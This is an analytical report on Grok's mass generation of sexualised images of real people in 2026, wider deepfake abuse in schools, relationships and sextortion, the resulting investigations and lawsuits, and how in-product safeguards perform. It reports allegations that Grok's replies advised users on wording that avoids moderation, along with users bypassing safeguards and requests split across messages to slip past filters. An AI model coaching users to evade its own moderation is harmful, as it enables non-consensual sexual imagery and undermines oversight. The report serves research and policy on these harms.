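Virginia, which sued Musk's companies in November 2026, argues that the paywall did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). CIR saw some benefit in the paywall, because a person who has given billing details is easier to identify and finds it harder to return after a ban. Both points seem right. A paywall deters casual users, but it does not stop a subscriber who wants to digitally undress a colleague unless X uses its records to find him.

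CIR found that after the paywall was introduced, people could still make such images on Grok's website without a login or a bank card, and could pass its age check by ticking a box.

On 14 January, X went further and said that nobody could use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Afterwards, Grok mostly stopped putting women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could make sexual images in private. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that audits online platforms, reports in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the images there were far more explicit than those on X and included full nudity and sexual acts. Counts of Grok's public posts therefore leave out its most explicit output.

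On the same day, Musk posted that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" when the adult setting is on, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), which reproduces the post. The rule only works if the software can distinguish real people from invented ones.

In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when they told it the subjects had not consented. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, adds that Virginia's investigators later found Grok's moderation inconsistent. They also allege that Grok's replies included advice on avoiding the words that triggered moderation.

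### What share of Grok's images were sexualised

The table lists the main counts by date. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a British nonprofit that campaigns against online hate. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X, and a court dismissed the suit.

| Who counted | Dates | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | About half |
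| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images, chosen at random | Photorealistic sexualised images of anybody | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | A later set of Grok's images on X | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 2.94% to 3.05% |

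Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They called their estimate conservative. It left out men and children, so one would expect it to be lower than CCDH's.

AI Forensics' two samples are the most useful for judging the January restrictions, because the same group counted the same sort of picture before and after. The share fell by at least four fifths. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had installed some safeguards, which is probably right. But the 14 January block can't explain much of the fall, because X announced it on the last day of the second sample. The paywall is a likelier cause, perhaps along with changes that X didn't announce. Even if Grok refused nothing new, the paywall could have lowered the share if the people who stopped using Grok were mostly those who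 wanted it to undress somebody.

### How CCDH got to three million

CCDH's best-known figure is its estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the numbers behind it. CCDH used an AI tool to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 of them (64.975%) as sexualised. It multiplied this share by the number of images Grok had posted, about 4.6 million, and got 3,002,712, or about 190 a minute.

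A random sample of 20,000 has a small sampling error. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. Here that is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, 0.66 points in either direction, which is about 31,000 images on the total. If sampling were the only source of error, the true number would probably lie between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

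But the AI tool could also have labelled images wrongly, and a larger sample would not fix that. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for the tool. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. We can't tell from the score alone which kind of mistake was more common.

- If every mistake was a false alarm, precision was about 90.5%. Only about 11,760 of the 12,995 flagged images were then sexualised, which gives a total of 2.7 million.
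- If every mistake was a missed image, recall was about 90.5%. The sample then contained about 14,360 sexualised images, which gives a total of 3.3 million.
- If the two kinds of mistake were equally common, they cancel out and the total stays at 3.0 million.

The tool's possible error, about 300,000 images either way, is therefore roughly ten times the sampling error, assuming CCDH tested the tool on a similar mix of pictures. Even with that error, the low end is 2.7 million images, so the basic finding doesn't change.

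The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH classed 101 of the 20,000 images as sexualised images likely to depict children, and scaled this up to 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and false positives can also distort the estimate more. If the tool wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, unless somebody checked each one. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sampled images of children were still available on X on 15 January.

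CCDH's figure of three million is the number of images, not victims, and one person could appear in dozens of them. The count includes images of people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH didn't look at the requests, so an image of an invented woman generated from a written description counted the same as an edited photo of a classmate.

### Why 65% and 3% can both be right

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok weeks after the restrictions. They used ten accounts, created for the study, to record Grok's latest public replies at random times each day. This produced about two million conversations, 51,477 of which contained an image that Grok had made. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

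An AI model then looked for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. It flagged 2,643. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full sample. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 requests in which the user wrote as if the photo were their own.

Fontana and colleagues counted a picture only if it showed a real person, the user had asked for sexualised content, and a human agreed that both were true. CCDH applied none of these tests, so its count would include a swimwear picture of an invented woman that Fontana and colleagues would exclude.

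The dates matter at least as much. CCDH sampled the peak of a craze, when anyone could use the tool for free and strangers were copying one another's requests. AI Forensics' samples help separate the effect of the dates from that of the definitions, because "minimal attire" is closer to CCDH's definition than to Fontana and colleagues'. The share of pictures showing minimal attire had already fallen from about half to under 10% by mid-January. So most of the gap between 65% and 3% probably comes from changes on X, and a smaller part from the stricter definition. This division is rough because none of these groups applied both definitions to the same pictures.

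Fontana and colleagues may also have undercounted, though neither of two possible corrections brings the share near 65%. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures could include many of the worst cases, since X or the user may have deleted the pictures because they were abusive. If all of these conversations were abusive, the share would be 5.8%. The researchers also rechecked only 100 of the roughly 47,400 conversations that the AI model had passed over. They consider missed cases rare, but one missed case per hundred would add about 470 and raise the share to 4%.

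The sample contained only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it usually left out requests that Grok refused, and the 3% doesn't measure its refusal rate. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%. Abusive requests appeared throughout the five weeks, which suggests a steady habit among some users rather than the end of the January craze.

### Who made the requests, and of whom

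The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, or 4.2% of those that had asked Grok for an image. The 170 accounts with more than one case were responsible for 56.2% of the total. The nine most active were responsible for 20.3%, an average of about 34 cases each.

The true concentration is probably higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's replies and may have missed other cases from the same accounts. One person can also run several accounts. The concentration is encouraging for X, which could have prevented a fifth of the cases in the sample by suspending nine accounts, at least until their owners opened new ones. In January, CIR recommended watching high-volume accounts and found that only six of the 20 most prolific in its own sample had joined in 2025. Most of the others were established accounts, so their owners had something to lose from a suspension.

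Most cases (85.9%) targeted a single person, and 80.9% of the people depicted appeared to be women. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% as private individuals, about the same share as celebrities or content creators. This last figure is uncertain because the AI model that assigned the roles was right only 52% of the time in a check. The two people who checked it also often disagreed with each other, because a picture and a short profile are rarely enough to tell whether somebody is a public figure.

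About three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of edit, and in some, the user attached a second picture to show which costume to copy. A filter that judges each message separately can easily miss such requests.

### xAI's position

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The company says sexual content involving minors is abhorrent and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that they broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It reports some users to the police, and it is suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

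On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two methods people were using to bypass the safeguards and make child abuse images. Virginia alleges that users openly shared such methods and that Musk's companies were slow to respond.

But circumvention is a poor explanation for most of the cases in these counts. People who have to work hard to defeat a safeguard don't usually all paste the same blunt request, and about half of Grok's images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in very little clothing. The company could reply that it forbids "explicit" images and that a bikini is not explicit. That would cover many of the pictures, but X named bikinis in its January restriction, so by then it had accepted that they were part of the problem.

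Virginia argues that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It cites xAI's published instructions for Grok, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. It also cites the "spicy mode" that xAI advertised, and argues that most major developers had built their products to refuse sexualised images. Vergnolle adds that, according to internal documents described by the Washington Post, the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. This is good evidence that xAI chose looser limits than its competitors. It is weaker evidence that the company wanted people to undress strangers, since a developer may loosen limits on adult content with invented people in mind and not think enough about real ones.

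X's restrictions also don't cover other companies' products that use the same model, such as the xAI-based app that the Tech Transparency Project tested. The app's developer could tighten its moderation settings himself, which suggests that xAI leaves at least some of those settings to its customers. A person who can no longer get a picture from Grok's account may therefore get it from an app that doesn't mention Grok.

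### Investigations by regulators

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), opened on 12 January, concerns whether the company that provides X properly assessed the risks of illegal content and protected users, including children, from it. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the case does not include xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can do about images that people create with a standalone chatbot. The case does not cover a nude picture that someone makes on Grok's website and keeps, even though the same software makes images on X.

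On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and X then changed its systems. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom will now concentrate on how X handles illegal content and complaints. The case is still open, and Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can conclude that the company broke the law.

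The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. The investigation was still pending in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. X might argue that Grok was a separate service run by another company. The Commission's decision will matter to any platform that adds a chatbot built by a sister company.

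This case is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in late 2025, partly for misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has backed X's attempt to have that fine annulled, so a decision against X over Grok might meet the same opposition. Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster than any of the European regulators, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January.

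### Lawsuits

US officials first responded with letters. In January, California's attorney general gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the images, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Baltimore sued in March, the largest city to have done so, according to Insurance Journal (2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue.

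All three rely on consumer protection law, and the two states concentrate on what the companies told the public about Grok's safety. The states probably chose this focus because Section 230 covers what users create, not what a company says about its own safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. That claim is more ambitious because a court would have to judge the design directly.

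Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. The totals depend on how a court counts violations, and Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic counted separately. If a court found 100 violations in Oregon, the maximum would be $2.5 million, which is very little for SpaceX. A court order to change the product could matter more. Popular AI notes that the order's wording would determine how much freedom the engineers have in choosing a fix.

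More than a dozen individuals have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January (Delouya and Gold, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). Three women began a class action that had five plaintiffs by July. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that one of them, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a childhood photo. The suit now also names Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, which it accuses of releasing an early model without adequate safeguards. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, in which the plaintiff alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive outputs to train it further.

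In the United Kingdom, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. The company denies the claim and argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anybody's right to privacy. The pictures reveal nothing about Asato's real body, and people who saw the request above a picture would know it was fake. But if a court accepted the argument in full, people would have less protection the more openly somebody faked their image, and on X the request was nearly always public.

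## How the images are used in harassment, stalking, schools and extortion

Images from nudify sites and face-swap apps often stay on phones or in private chats, unlike Grok's public replies on X, so researchers have relied on surveys, interviews, court papers and forum posts to learn how the images are used.

### How many people are affected

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues ran the most detailed recent survey of people who admit to AI sexual abuse, and Hedrih (2026) summarises it in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier survey in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the result of a larger one. The main sources on teenagers are Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and a study led by Chad Steel of George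 Mason University, which The Jerusalem Post reported.

| Source | Who answered | Say it happened to them | Say they have done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over 16,000 people in 10 countries | 2.2% | Not given |
| Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Over 14% | About 8% |
| Hedrih | 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US | Not given | 3.2% |
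| Thorn | Teenagers, in a US survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | 6% | Not given |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Not given | 8% |
| The Jerusalem Post | 557 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 36.3% | 55.3% |

Estimates for adults vary partly because surveys use different definitions. The survey of 6,109 people counted any digitally altered sexual image, made with or without AI. Umbach and colleagues counted AI images separately, and another 1.4% of their respondents admitted to the same acts with altered images that involved no AI. Figures for victims are also probably too low, because people can report only the images they know about.

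Umbach and colleagues asked people how many times, since turning 18, they had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual ..." of another adult without permission. The question describes the act without calling it abuse, so more people probably admitted to it. The rate was 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The plain average is 4.1%, so the researchers presumably weighted the overall rate of 3.2% by population. The question misses nearly everything that happens in schools because it covers only adults sharing images of other adults.

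Common Sense Media's question was much looser: "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" A teenager who had made a picture of an invented person would truthfully say yes, so the 8% figure overstates abuse of real people. Underreporting may push the figure in the other direction, since teenagers are reluctant to admit such things, as lead researcher Supreet Mann argues in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*. Boys were more likely than girls to say yes (11% against 4%).

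Steel's figures are far above everyone else's. If many of the pictures showed the teenagers themselves, a broad definition might explain why 55.3% had made a "nudified" image, but it can hardly explain why 36.3% said someone had targeted them, six times Thorn's figure. The two studies may have recruited their respondents very differently, and it is safer to treat Steel's as an outlier until someone replicates it. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) is closer to Thorn. In a study with the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL, it estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the past year, including one in 25 children in some countries.

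### Classmates and teachers

WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought* describes the usual pattern, in which a teenage boy saves a girl's photo from Instagram or Snapchat, puts it through a nudify app, and the fake image spreads through the school. WIRED and Indicator mapped the cases they could find, and Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* puts the total at 88 incidents in 28 countries. The map includes only cases that reached the news, and many of the articles don't say how many pupils were affected. Comparing the 640 students with UNICEF's 1.2 million gives some idea of how few cases become public.

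New cases have emerged since that tally. In June 2026, German police were investigating two pupils suspected of spreading AI-generated nudes of girls at their school, according to News4teachers' *Schüler produzieren und verbreiten KI-Nacktbilder von Mitschülerinnen* (2026). Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) reports that boys at a North Carolina middle school face juvenile charges over AI-generated nude images of girls aged 13 and 14, made from a softball photo.

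The largest school case covered here is in Pennsylvania. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises a complaint by the families of 13 girls, which alleges that two boys made about 350 explicit images of at least 59 girls from yearbooks, school photos, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats, and shared them through Discord and other services. According to the complaint, both boys pleaded guilty to 59 felony counts in March 2026. The families also allege that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 and failed to act properly on it, and that the boys kept making images until at least May 2024. The filing contains no reply from the school, and no court has ruled on these claims.

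A pupil can make her own Instagram account private, but the girls didn't control several of those sources, such as yearbooks. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has urged schools to reconsider posting pupils' photos after more than 100 cases in which people made malicious AI content from images on schools' social media accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target School Communities in Australia* (2026). Those cases include memes and mocking videos as well as sexual material.

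Teachers are targets too. In a survey reported in Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*, almost one in four secondary teachers said a pupil at their school had made a sexual image of a classmate, and one in ten knew a colleague who had been targeted. These figures don't show the share of schools affected, because several teachers may have reported the same incident. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a pupil who used a fake social media account to impersonate a teacher and post sexual deepfakes made with the teacher's wedding photos.

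Young people seem to find the tools differently from other users. Of the small group in Thorn's survey who admitted making deepfake nudes of others, 71% had found the technology on social media and 53% through a search engine, according to Education Week (2025). Social media accounted for under 4% of visits to the biggest nudify websites, so web traffic may understate how much adverts and promotional videos matter for teenagers.

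### Partners and former partners

Adults most often target current and former sexual partners, according to a survey by Umbach and colleagues. In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 Australian adults to learn more about how this happens. Fifteen were victims and 10 had made or shared such images.

One man, whom the researchers call Eugene, took photos from his former partner's Facebook page that nobody could trace back to Eugene. He turned them into sexual images, set up fake profiles of his ex on three dating apps and put the images in private folders that he opened to anyone who made contact. He said his ex had cheated and "deserved this". Another man sent pictures of a former partner, who was also his employee, to workplace WhatsApp groups and to one that included her adult daughter. In every interview where somebody wanted to cause harm, the target was a partner, a former partner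 or someone who had turned down a romantic approach.

With these tools, a vengeful ex no longer needs a real intimate picture, so people who never sent one can also be targeted. The tools are not necessarily creating many new abusers among former partners, though. Seven of the ten perpetrators had also used genuine intimate images to abuse people, so deepfakes may have been one more method for them.

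### Stalking and harassment of women in public life

Fake images can put victims at risk offline. In interviews reported in *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), one woman described discovering that somebody had opened an OnlyFans account in her name and filled it with her face on another woman's body. Another received threats to come to her workplace, have her beaten and kill her mother. The paper also cites earlier findings that victims of image abuse may face stalking, particularly when the abuser publishes their personal details. These accounts don't establish how often stalkers use deepfakes or whether prosecutors include deepfakes in the charges.

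Women in politics face a more public form of this abuse. In 2024, the American Sunlight Project found tens of thousands of synthetic NCII images or videos of 26 members of the US Congress on eleven deepfake pornography sites, Ding and colleagues report. Twenty-five of the 26 were women, although women held fewer than a third of the seats. We can't tell from this count whether the people who made the images wanted to drive anyone out of politics or just wanted to look at them. Either way, the women have to live with the images. Ding and colleagues cite research on victims who retreat from online spaces for fear of harassment, which someone campaigning for votes can't easily do.

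ISD describes an X user who asked Grok to put a woman in a niqab, and threads of increasingly vulgar requests. ISD argues that making the requests in public suggests the users wanted the woman to know about them.

### Sextortion

Sextortion means threatening to release sexual images of someone unless they pay or do as they are told. Four of the 15 victims in Flynn and colleagues' interviews had experienced something similar. In one case, a woman on Facebook held a friendly video call with the victim, who then received sexual deepfakes of herself and a demand for money. In another, the caller tried to get a man to undress on camera. He refused, ended the call and blocked the caller, who then took a shirtless photo from his Facebook page and altered it. He wouldn't pay, and the caller sent the altered photo to at least one of his friends.

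Before deepfake tools, the scam failed if the target kept his clothes on. In the second case, refusing to undress didn't protect him. Four cases in 15 can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because a recruitment company found the volunteers in its own database. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that there is little data on how common threats to share intimate images are.

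Extortion can happen without an image. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 0.3% of respondents said they had threatened to share an altered image that did not exist. As convincing fakes become common, these bluffs become easier to believe.

### What people say they want

ISD collected 109,972 posts about synthetic NCII from more than 30 platforms between 1 December 2025 and 5 March 2026, and read some of them closely for motives. Some writers clearly wanted sexual gratification, including a man who said it was his kink to "see real girls nude". Others wanted to punish the person depicted. One asked for images of a teacher to get her fired. Another wanted to leak a fake nude into a woman's group chat "while she's at the peak of her instability", and promised to report back on what happened.

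On 4chan, an anonymous message board, users call people who make the pictures "wizards", and some makers say they do it for recognition. A few post links to Patreon profiles and ask for money.

ISD concludes that power and control drive this activity more fundamentally than sexual desire. The requests it quotes fit that conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The 109,972 posts include promotion and general discussion, and only 45 mention "my girlfriend" and 30 "my ex" as the target. People who post requests in public are also more likely than others to want an audience, and the data leave out anyone who makes a picture of a colleague and tells nobody.

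People who answer surveys give milder reasons. In Umbach and colleagues' study, people who had created images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off, and people who had shared them most often called it fun or a joke. Even so, 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation, and 12% of creators and 20% of sharers said they did it for money. These figures are probably too low, because people tend to describe their own behaviour kindly. The real mix of motives most likely lies between the two kinds of evidence.

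Among the sharers, 56% had shared images of men and 41% images of women, although other evidence indicates that most victims are women. Flynn and colleagues' interviews offer a possible explanation. One man made images of his male friends in sexual acts with other men and had them printed on T-shirts for their stag parties. Another made similar images of a friend whom the group teased for "acting a bit gay". Men may think of this as banter and admit to it more readily than to making nudes of a woman.

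### Forums where people ask for images

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied a persistent 4chan discussion devoted to synthetic NCII. Without ever looking at the pictures, the researchers collected 282,154 posts from 9 June to 21 November 2025, labelled some by hand, and used those to train software that sorted the rest.

The software found 17,702 requests for an image, of which only 62 (0.4%) drew a reply containing a picture or a tool. That is surprisingly low for what ISD describes as a request marketplace. The true share is probably higher, because the software was fairly weak at recognising what a post was doing (an F1 score of 0.68) and some exchanges moved to Telegram or to Session, an encrypted messaging app. But the same threads held 111,470 posts that shared finished content, so most makers seem to post pictures of people they chose themselves rather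 than fill requests.

A person whose request for an image goes unanswered may learn to make one or pay a nudify site instead. Medeiros and colleagues could follow only the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 71 began by chatting or making requests and later posted their own images. Before posting them, 40 of the 71 had contact with a user who taught others. The teaching may have led them to make images, or people already keen to learn may have sought out teachers.

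Most targets were famous. The software labelled 6,098 requests as for celebrities and 190 as for private individuals. Users also shared 156 LoRA files for making likenesses of 141 female celebrities. ISD found people on 4chan asking for images of their own sisters and cousins, so private individuals are targeted there too. But someone who wants a picture of a classmate has less reason to visit a forum like this now that an app can make one in a minute.

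### Why a fake image injures somebody

Many people think sexual deepfakes do little harm. Of the American teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 23% agreed that it is less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". According to Flynn and colleagues, the same argument was used before 2023 to justify leaving deepfakes out of image-abuse law in England and Wales. Jacques (2025) reports in *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* that about a quarter of 1,700 people surveyed there found it acceptable to make, view, share or sell such images without consent, or were neutral about it.

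Viewers often don't know that the images are fake. The woman with the fake OnlyFans account found that one of her managers had followed it. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". Flynn and colleagues consider having to prove an image false the main harm that deepfakes add to older forms of image abuse. A victim has to raise the subject herself with an employer or a police officer, and she has no original photo to show because the body in the picture never existed. An abuser can exploit this. One woman's former partner sent her the pictures, insisted that they were of her and said that nobody else would know.

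A fake image can hurt even when everybody knows it is fake. The joke on the stag-party T-shirts depended on the guests knowing that the groom had done no such thing, and they could still laugh at him. Humiliation requires only that other people see somebody in a degrading position that she didn't choose, and a fake can show that as well as a photograph. At Westfield High School in New Jersey, boys made fake nudes of more than 30 classmates in 2023. Girls there described the humiliation of continuing to sit in lessons with the boys who had made them, though their classmates presumably knew by then that an app had produced the pictures.

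Viewers' sexual response may depend on whether they believe an image is real. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a research review, describes an experiment in which 57 people looked at genuine photos of models in underwear or swimwear after being told that each was either real or artificial. The more real they thought a picture was, the more aroused they said they felt. Labeling an image as artificial might therefore make it less appealing to viewers.

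Some of the harm comes before anyone has seen an image. A woman whose friend had only threatened to make and send nudes described "really bad anxiety" about the constant possibility that it would happen. Another said that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out", and she left social media and group chats. People who haven't been targeted worry too. In Common Sense Media's survey, 67% of teenagers were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a deepfake, and 30% of those had made their accounts private.

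These accounts come from interviews with 15 adults in one country, with no comparison group. Several of the victims were also dealing with an abusive partner, so it is hard to say how much of their distress came from the image. The interviews are better evidence of how the harm works than of how common or severe it is.

### Which misuse depends on which design choice

Public posting matters most for harassment on X, where Fontana and colleagues showed that making the picture and publishing it had become a single act. ISD found more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from late December to 11 January. After X imposed restrictions, there were over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March. This drop is the closest thing to a measurement of how demand responds to a product change, but it is imperfect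 because press attention and the novelty faded during the same weeks.

In school cases, the images circulate among students, often in private. Among teenagers who had shared AI-generated sexual content or knew someone who had, 55% said it was shared through disappearing posts on apps such as Snapchat, 48% through private group chats and 45% through direct messages. Keeping AI edits off public feeds would therefore do little for a girl whose classmates share her picture privately.

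Secrecy matters most to former partners, classmates and blackmailers. They depend on tools that accept another person's photo without notifying her. A blackmailer also needs the image to stay unpublished until the victim decides whether to pay. The evidence that secrecy matters is partly direct, because perpetrators told Flynn and colleagues that they hadn't expected consequences. One said his group "didn't really assume that it was going to come back to her". On 4chan, more than 95% of posts carried no name. Nobody has tested whether notifying the person pictured or verifying the customer's identity would have deterred anyone.

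The evidence that **low prices** encourage misuse is mostly inference. The perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues quote talked about how easy the tools were and hardly mentioned cost. *My body is not your Porn* reports prices as low as 2,000 won (about $1.50) per image in South Korea and argues that they encouraged people to experiment and to repeat the abuse. That is plausible and fits the scale of some cases. The nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues studied charged an average of $0.31 an image. At that price, the 350 pictures in the Lancaster complaint would have cost about $110, though nobody has said publicly what the boys used or whether they paid. Low prices should also matter for sextortion, because a scammer has to make many pictures for every victim who pays.

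The evidence is strongest for ease of use, because it comes from the perpetrators themselves. One man googled the tools, clicked on one from a list and put the picture in. Another, who found the task surprisingly simple, said he "didn't worry about it" until he got home. People like these might never have taken the trouble in 2017. The seven who had also abused people with genuine images would probably have found another way. No study has measured how many abusers belong to each group.

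## Safeguards inside the product and how well they work

Safeguards are technical measures that stop, limit or trace misuse, as distinct from written rules against it. An image editor can apply them when someone opens the feature, uploads a photo, writes an instruction or waits for the result, and it can keep records afterwards. Many consumer products do none of this, including 109 of the 155 face-swap apps in the audit. Safeguards work best against people who make a fake nude on impulse with whatever tool comes up first, because they may give up if the tool refuses.

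### Who may use the feature

A provider can require a login, proof of age, a payment or an identity document before letting someone use the editor. These checks don't screen what the user asks the tool to make, but they are useful because the provider then knows whom to ban.

X limited Grok's image tools to paying users in January 2026, and the share of revealing pictures fell sharply at about that time. CIR noted that X accepts cryptocurrency, so some subscribers never give traceable billing details, but it still expects the extra trouble to put off most casual users.

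A paywall makes access harder for people who have no bank card and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. It also doesn't restrict a provider's other ways to access the tool, such as Grok's own website.

### Checks on the uploaded photo

A nudity filter is usually a classifier, a model that learns from labelled pictures and then scores each new picture. The provider sets the threshold above which the product refuses. A lower threshold catches more nudes but also blocks more harmless holiday photos.

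This check works well against face swaps, because a user who wants a nude result has to upload an image of a nude body. It is nearly useless against undressing, because the uploaded photo shows a clothed person.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much image editors take the photo into account. They used 660 pictures, half harmless and half unsafe, from 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. Each picture came with the same nine instructions. Three were for ordinary edits, such as adjusting the brightness, three were to hide sensitive content, and three were to make the picture more harmful. The researchers ran all 5,940 combinations on four systems: 2025 versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's image editor, Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, and the downloadable Qwen model that it runs on.

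When an unsafe picture came with an ordinary instruction, Gemini refused 24.2% of the time and OpenAI's editor refused 22.4% of the time. Both did better with sexual pictures. Across all nine instructions, Gemini returned an image for 24.4% of requests with an unsafe sexual picture and 65.2% of requests with a harmless picture in the same category. For OpenAI's editor, the figures were 14.8% and 60.4%. Because a third of the instructions were harmful, a perfect system would have returned an image for about 67% of the requests with harmless pictures, and both came fairly close. Yang and colleagues suggest that nudity detection works better than detection of other unsafe content because developers have been refining it for over a decade.

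They also admit that it is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten a picture that is already sexual. Refusing would hinder a photographer working with a consenting model, but it would also rightly deny help to someone polishing an abusive picture.

Software can also estimate **apparent age** from a face, but it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A provider that wants to miss few children has to turn away some young-looking adults, which seems a small drawback. In January 2026, a CIR staff member found that Grok's website would make a sexualised edit of their own childhood photo. OpenAI said it set stricter limits for content involving minors in Sora 2, its video model.

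**Known faces** are easy to check for if the provider has a list. The software turns each uploaded face into a string of numbers and looks for a close match on the list. This can protect film stars and politicians, but a classmate wouldn't be listed. To protect her, the provider would need to have her face on file and scan the face in every upload, including those of people who never use the product.

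At its launch, Sora accepted photos as a starting point only if there were no people in them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). This rule avoided the need to judge nudity, age or consent, but it also excluded family pictures, which are a large part of what people want to edit.

### Checks on the instruction

The simplest way to screen requests is with a list of banned words. A better way is to have a language model check each request against the provider's policy. CIR argues that even a simple word list would have helped in January, because so many of the abusive requests repeated one another.

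Yang and colleagues found that refusals depended far more on the instruction than on the picture. Gemini refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's editor refused 81.6%, and whether the picture was safe made almost no difference. Some of these refusals may be triggered by particular words in the instructions rather than their meaning. OpenAI's editor refused one harmful instruction every time but accepted another a third of the time, although a separate moderation tool had given both the same risk score.

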